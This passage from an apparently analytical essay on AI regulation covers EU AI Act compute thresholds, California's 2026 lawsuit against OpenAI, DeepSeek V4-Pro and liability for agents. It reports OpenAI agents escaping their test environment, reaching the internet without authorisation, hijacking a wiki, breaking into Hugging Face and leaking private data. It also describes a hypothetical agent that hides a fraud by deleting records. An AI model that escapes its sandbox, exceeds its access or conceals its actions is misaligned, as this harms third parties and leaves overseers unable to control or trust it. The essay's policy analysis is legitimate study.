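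In the EU, the duties for systemic risk depend on whether a model is supplied, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI never released the main model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Only days earlier, the US government had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 broadly. If OpenAI was supplying Sol in Europe by then, the AI Act would apply more clearly to Sol than to the model that did most of the damage.

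*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and tests them against possible objections, including the Act's exception for research. No court has settled whether the Act covers internal use. OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents took over a German wiki, which suggests that companies may report an accident before anyone has decided whether the law requires it. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the breakout.

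A yearly audit would probably not have prevented the July attack either, since only about six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the break-in.

### California's lawsuit and liability after harm

A state can also sue a company after something goes wrong, without first showing that a model or company crossed a threshold. California did this on November 16, 2026. Its complaint relies on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community.

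Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct the state calls risky. California is also seeking civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, though a court might count many violations. Having to change its practices may matter more to OpenAI than the money.

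The main dispute will probably be whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The California Attorney General calls it "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The complaint also says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in late May gives this second claim some support but does not prove that the people in charge understood the danger.

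OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first argument could work against OpenAI, because a danger every major lab knows about is easier to foresee.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the related legal argument that a company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On this view, companies that already know agents sometimes exceed their instructions cannot avoid responsibility just because nobody could predict what a particular agent would do. The paper cites mostly negligence cases, many of them from Australia and Britain. California's claims have their own legal tests, so the court may find the argument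 persuasive but is not bound by it.

Courts have ruled both ways on public nuisance claims against manufacturers. A California appeals court upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017, though it reduced the number of homes the companies had to pay to clean up. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. A claim about software that broke into another company's servers would be more novel than either of these.

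Liability's main advantage is its breadth, since a company can't escape these laws by keeping a model private, earning no revenue or training with fewer operations. The duty always applies, so it has no start date. But a company may not learn exactly what the duty required until a court rules, perhaps years later.

Liability also depends on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to a company. Hugging Face detected the July attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. California still took nearly four months after the admission to sue. Other states may seek their own evidence. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the attack. An attack that left fewer traces, or came from a model that thousands of people had downloaded, would be much harder to take to court.

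### A free model close to the EU threshold

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a preview of V4-Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download free of charge. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The result is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training on about 34 trillion tokens, 6 percent more than the figure in the calculation, would have reached it. The EU also counts post-training and the generation of artificial data, so the true total could be above or below the threshold, and only DeepSeek's records could show which.

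A difference of 6 percent would hardly affect what the model can do, but it would change DeepSeek's duties considerably. Below the threshold, DeepSeek must have only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data when it starts supplying the model in the EU, and officials may have nobody in Europe to contact. Above it, DeepSeek must appoint a representative and meet the systemic-risk duties, starting with a notification that can fall due long before release.

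Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor companies including DeepSeek. More staff would help the office check a developer's figures. China's filing rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so it doesn't apply to a download in Denver. The American state laws don't apply to the release either, because V4-Pro was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

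Export controls might make it harder for DeepSeek to train its next model, but they have no effect on running this one abroad. According to research Ansari cites, efficient open-weight models have made controlling AI through access to computing partly obsolete. Ansari also cites a warning that restricting access to open models without controlling hardware would merely move the risk elsewhere. Once the weights are public, any further duties fall on the people and companies that use them.

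### Building on someone else's model

Suppose a firm with 12 employees fine-tunes V4-Pro on a billion tokens of letters between landlords and tenants, and sells the result as an assistant for landlords. The fine-tuning takes about

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

That is roughly one ten-thousandth of the amount that would normally make the firm the provider of a new model in the EU. The fine-tuning would take about 200 chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed, and cost about $400. The actual cost would be higher because such a large model must be spread across many chips, which spend time exchanging data. But the job would still be far too small to attract attention as a large training run. The customer check proposed in 2024 could have identified the firm, but not shown whether its fine-tuning had damaged the model's safeguards.

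The firm's duties therefore depend mainly on what it sells. In the EU, it would be the provider of an AI system from its first sale there. The Act's transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, generally require that people know when they are communicating with an AI system. Heavier duties would start in December 2027, and only if the product had a purpose on the high-risk list. In Colorado, the firm would have a developer's duties from January 1, 2027 if it marketed the assistant for ranking rental applicants. If a landlord chose that use against the firm's terms, the duties might fall on the landlord alone.

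Small firms may not know about these rules. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, including descriptions of models and discussions about them. Just over 1,500 mentioned the AI Act, or about three in every 10,000. The other developers may comply without mentioning it, and many projects are probably outside its scope. The study recommends clearer guidance, automated checks and document templates on the platform, which would cost a firm of 12 much less than a lawyer.

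In the fourth activity, a company pays to use another firm's model through an API and builds an agent around it. Unlike the landlords' firm, it has a supplier that can monitor requests and cut off access. Ansari cites researchers who would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before directly regulating firms that modify models. That approach suits an agent built on an API, because the supplier still has some control. It is much less convincing for an open-weight model from abroad, whose developer may be beyond regulators' reach and can't repair copies that customers have changed.

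An agent can also change after its sale. Reed and colleagues describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate. An agent may also recruit other agents that its user has no reason to trust. A duty to test the agent before its first sale would therefore cover it only as it was at that point. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that national market surveillance authorities check systems after they reach the market, so they could in principle examine the changed version, though they would first need a reason to do so.

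Use-based laws also don't cover much of what agents do. Suppose an agent for a building company pays a fraudulent invoice and deletes the order that would have exposed it. This could do serious damage, but the duties in Colorado's law don't apply because it isn't a decision about a person's job, home or loan.

The building company may still have a claim under contract or negligence law. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite an American case in which a court let a claim proceed against the supplier of a hiring tool on the theory that it had acted as the employer's agent. Courts are therefore willing to consider holding the companies behind the software responsible, though it can remain unclear which of several companies should pay.

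It is also unsettled whether a company that deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents unless they can trace and insure the risk. They have a reason to emphasise this problem, because they propose a legal and technical system to solve it. Even so, an insurer would need some record of which agent did what.

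### An efficient model and a lab without revenue

Activities 5 and 6 are almost opposites. In activity 5, a company uses fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train a model that matches the previous year's best. If the earlier model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the new one needs only about 8 × 10²⁴.

Better algorithms are one way to do this. Ansari lists four others that researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for much longer on each question, which needs no extra training.

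If the company supplies the model in the EU, it has the basic duties for general-purpose models from that day. The heavier duties start only if the Commission designates the model, probably once outsiders have tested it or many businesses have started using it. That might be weeks or months after release, and by then people would have copied any open weights.

How serious this is depends on what officials learned from the earlier model. If they studied it for a year and found no serious danger, a cheaper equivalent is unlikely to create a new one. But the earlier model may have been safe only because its developer kept the weights private and blocked dangerous requests. If the new company publishes its weights, it spreads the same abilities without those protections.

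In the sixth activity, the compute threshold works as intended. A lab in California takes on SB 53's lighter duties when it begins the training run, before anyone knows what the model can do. Of all the duties in the table that concern a particular model, these start the earliest.

The heavier duties might come much later. If the lab starts selling and its revenue passes $500 million in 2029, they will begin in January 2030, when the model that made it a frontier developer might be several years old. EU duties would begin with the lab's first supply there, and Illinois would require an audit only after the lab also met the revenue condition. A lab that never sells anything could therefore keep working on more powerful models without triggering these later duties.

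### Early measures and late ones

In all six activities, the easiest quantities to measure are poor indicators of risk. OpenAI could estimate the size of its training runs before they started, but the figure would have been the same for a model that never left its test environment. A lab's revenue does not measure its security. DeepSeek's total training compute may be a little above or below the EU threshold without making V4-Pro noticeably safer or more dangerous.

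Measures that track risk more closely become available later. The unauthorised internet access in May was much better evidence of danger than the size of a training run, but it came only after training had begun, and people had to recognise its importance. The attack in July was clearer evidence still, but by then Hugging Face had already suffered the harm. Evaluations before release are well timed for a commercial product, but they can't prevent harm that occurs during the evaluations. Use in hiring or lending is closely connected to the person who may be harmed, but a duty based on it starts only when someone uses the system that way.

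The activities differ most in what anyone can still do at that late stage. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. A lab without revenue could do the same if it had kept its weights private. An agent's builder can switch it off, and the supplier of the underlying model can cut off access if the builder refuses. The landlords' firm can stop selling its assistant, but it can't prevent someone else from fine-tuning V4-Pro the same way. DeepSeek can't recall V4-Pro's weights, so a duty meant to prevent their misuse has to begin before it publishes them.
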